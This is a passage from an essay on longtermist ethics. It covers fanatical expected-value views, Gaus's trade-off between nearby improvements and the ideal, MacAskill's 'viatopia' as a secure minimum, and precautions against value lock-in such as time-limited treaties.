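Non-lexical views can also dominate decisions. MacAskill and Assadi consider views on which the best use of resources is a thousand, a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than typical uses. If each view is a tenth as likely as the one before but its stakes are at least a hundred times higher, the most extreme view always matters most, and expected value has no finite limit. A parliament would limit these views in the same way it limits lexical ones.

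### The ideal and the nearby improvement

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader challenges Moorhouse on whether people should aim at a narrow target. The reader accepts that near-best futures are rare, but compares society to a ship already drifting through better and worse regions of the sea, with a near-best future as an island. If we are likely to miss the island whatever we do, the reader suggests, it may be wiser to improve the ship and settle in a good region we can reach.

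Moorhouse replied that asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is a rule of thumb which, like maxipok, is useful only so far as it approximates expected value. He hopes that aiming for great futures and making ordinary ones slightly better will lead to similar actions. Concentrated power, for instance, seems bad for both aims.

The reader then raised a harder case from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, Gaus describes The Choice, in which making the nearest improvement means moving away from the ideal.

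Suppose society is now worth 0.3 on a scale where the ideal is 1. One reform would certainly raise it to 0.45 but leave it there permanently. Another would lower it to 0.2, with some chance of then reaching the ideal. By expected value, the second reform is better if that chance is above about 31%. If all that matters is reaching 0.4, the first is better unless the second is certain to succeed. If all that matters is reaching 0.6, the second is better even if its chance of success is one in a million. A high minimum can therefore lead people to take risks as reckless as those they would take if they cared only about reaching the ideal.

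Gaus also thought that we can judge societies like our own much more reliably than very different ones. That favours the first reform, because we can trust the estimate of 0.45 more than any estimate of the chance of reaching the ideal.

### Does a secure minimum keep better futures open?

People might not have to choose if they could secure a minimum now and aim higher later. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes this for the period when people develop superintelligent AI. MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a state of society that is on track for a near-best future. Society could reach this state before anyone knows what that future looks like, just as a teenager can get a good education before she knows what career she wants.

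He contrasts the idea with designing a perfect society, which people have repeatedly done badly, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". The second approach gives no way to decide which of many huge problems should come first, and could lead people to accept quick gains that make the long-term future worse.

MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want. A society might similarly need material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever future its members hope for. It would also need to keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. The list is provisional, and MacAskill sets no minimum for any item. Unlike the minimums in a pass/fail model, these goods would matter largely because of what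 they make possible later.

In the earlier example, suppose common-sense utopia has a chance r of developing into eutopia. The safety-focused option then leads to eutopia with probability 0.05 + 0.9r, which is more than 70% if r is above about 72%. In that case, even someone who thinks only eutopia is good enough should choose the safety-focused option.

There is reason to fear that r would be lower. Forethought notes that a future can lose most of its potential value without making anyone in it unhappy, and that people could engineer themselves to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. The inhabitants of common-sense utopia might therefore see nothing to fix. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1% in his earlier work. But this estimate averages over all futures in which humanity survives, and common-sense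 utopia would be a much better starting point than most of them.

A minimum can also close off better futures if the arrangements that secure it become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think that the lock-in of some set of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking each copy against a backup. Settlers might be able to defend star systems against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could last. Among other precautions, MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and treaties on space and digital rights that lapse unless governments renew them.

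The same precaution could change whether the strong world government is worth forming. Suppose its founders require it to dissolve after a century, and let s be the chance that it refuses and stays in power for good. In a civilisation that lasts a million years, the loss from one century of authoritarian rule is negligible, so forming the government changes expected value by about 0.01 − 0.05s. It is therefore worth forming if s is below 20%.
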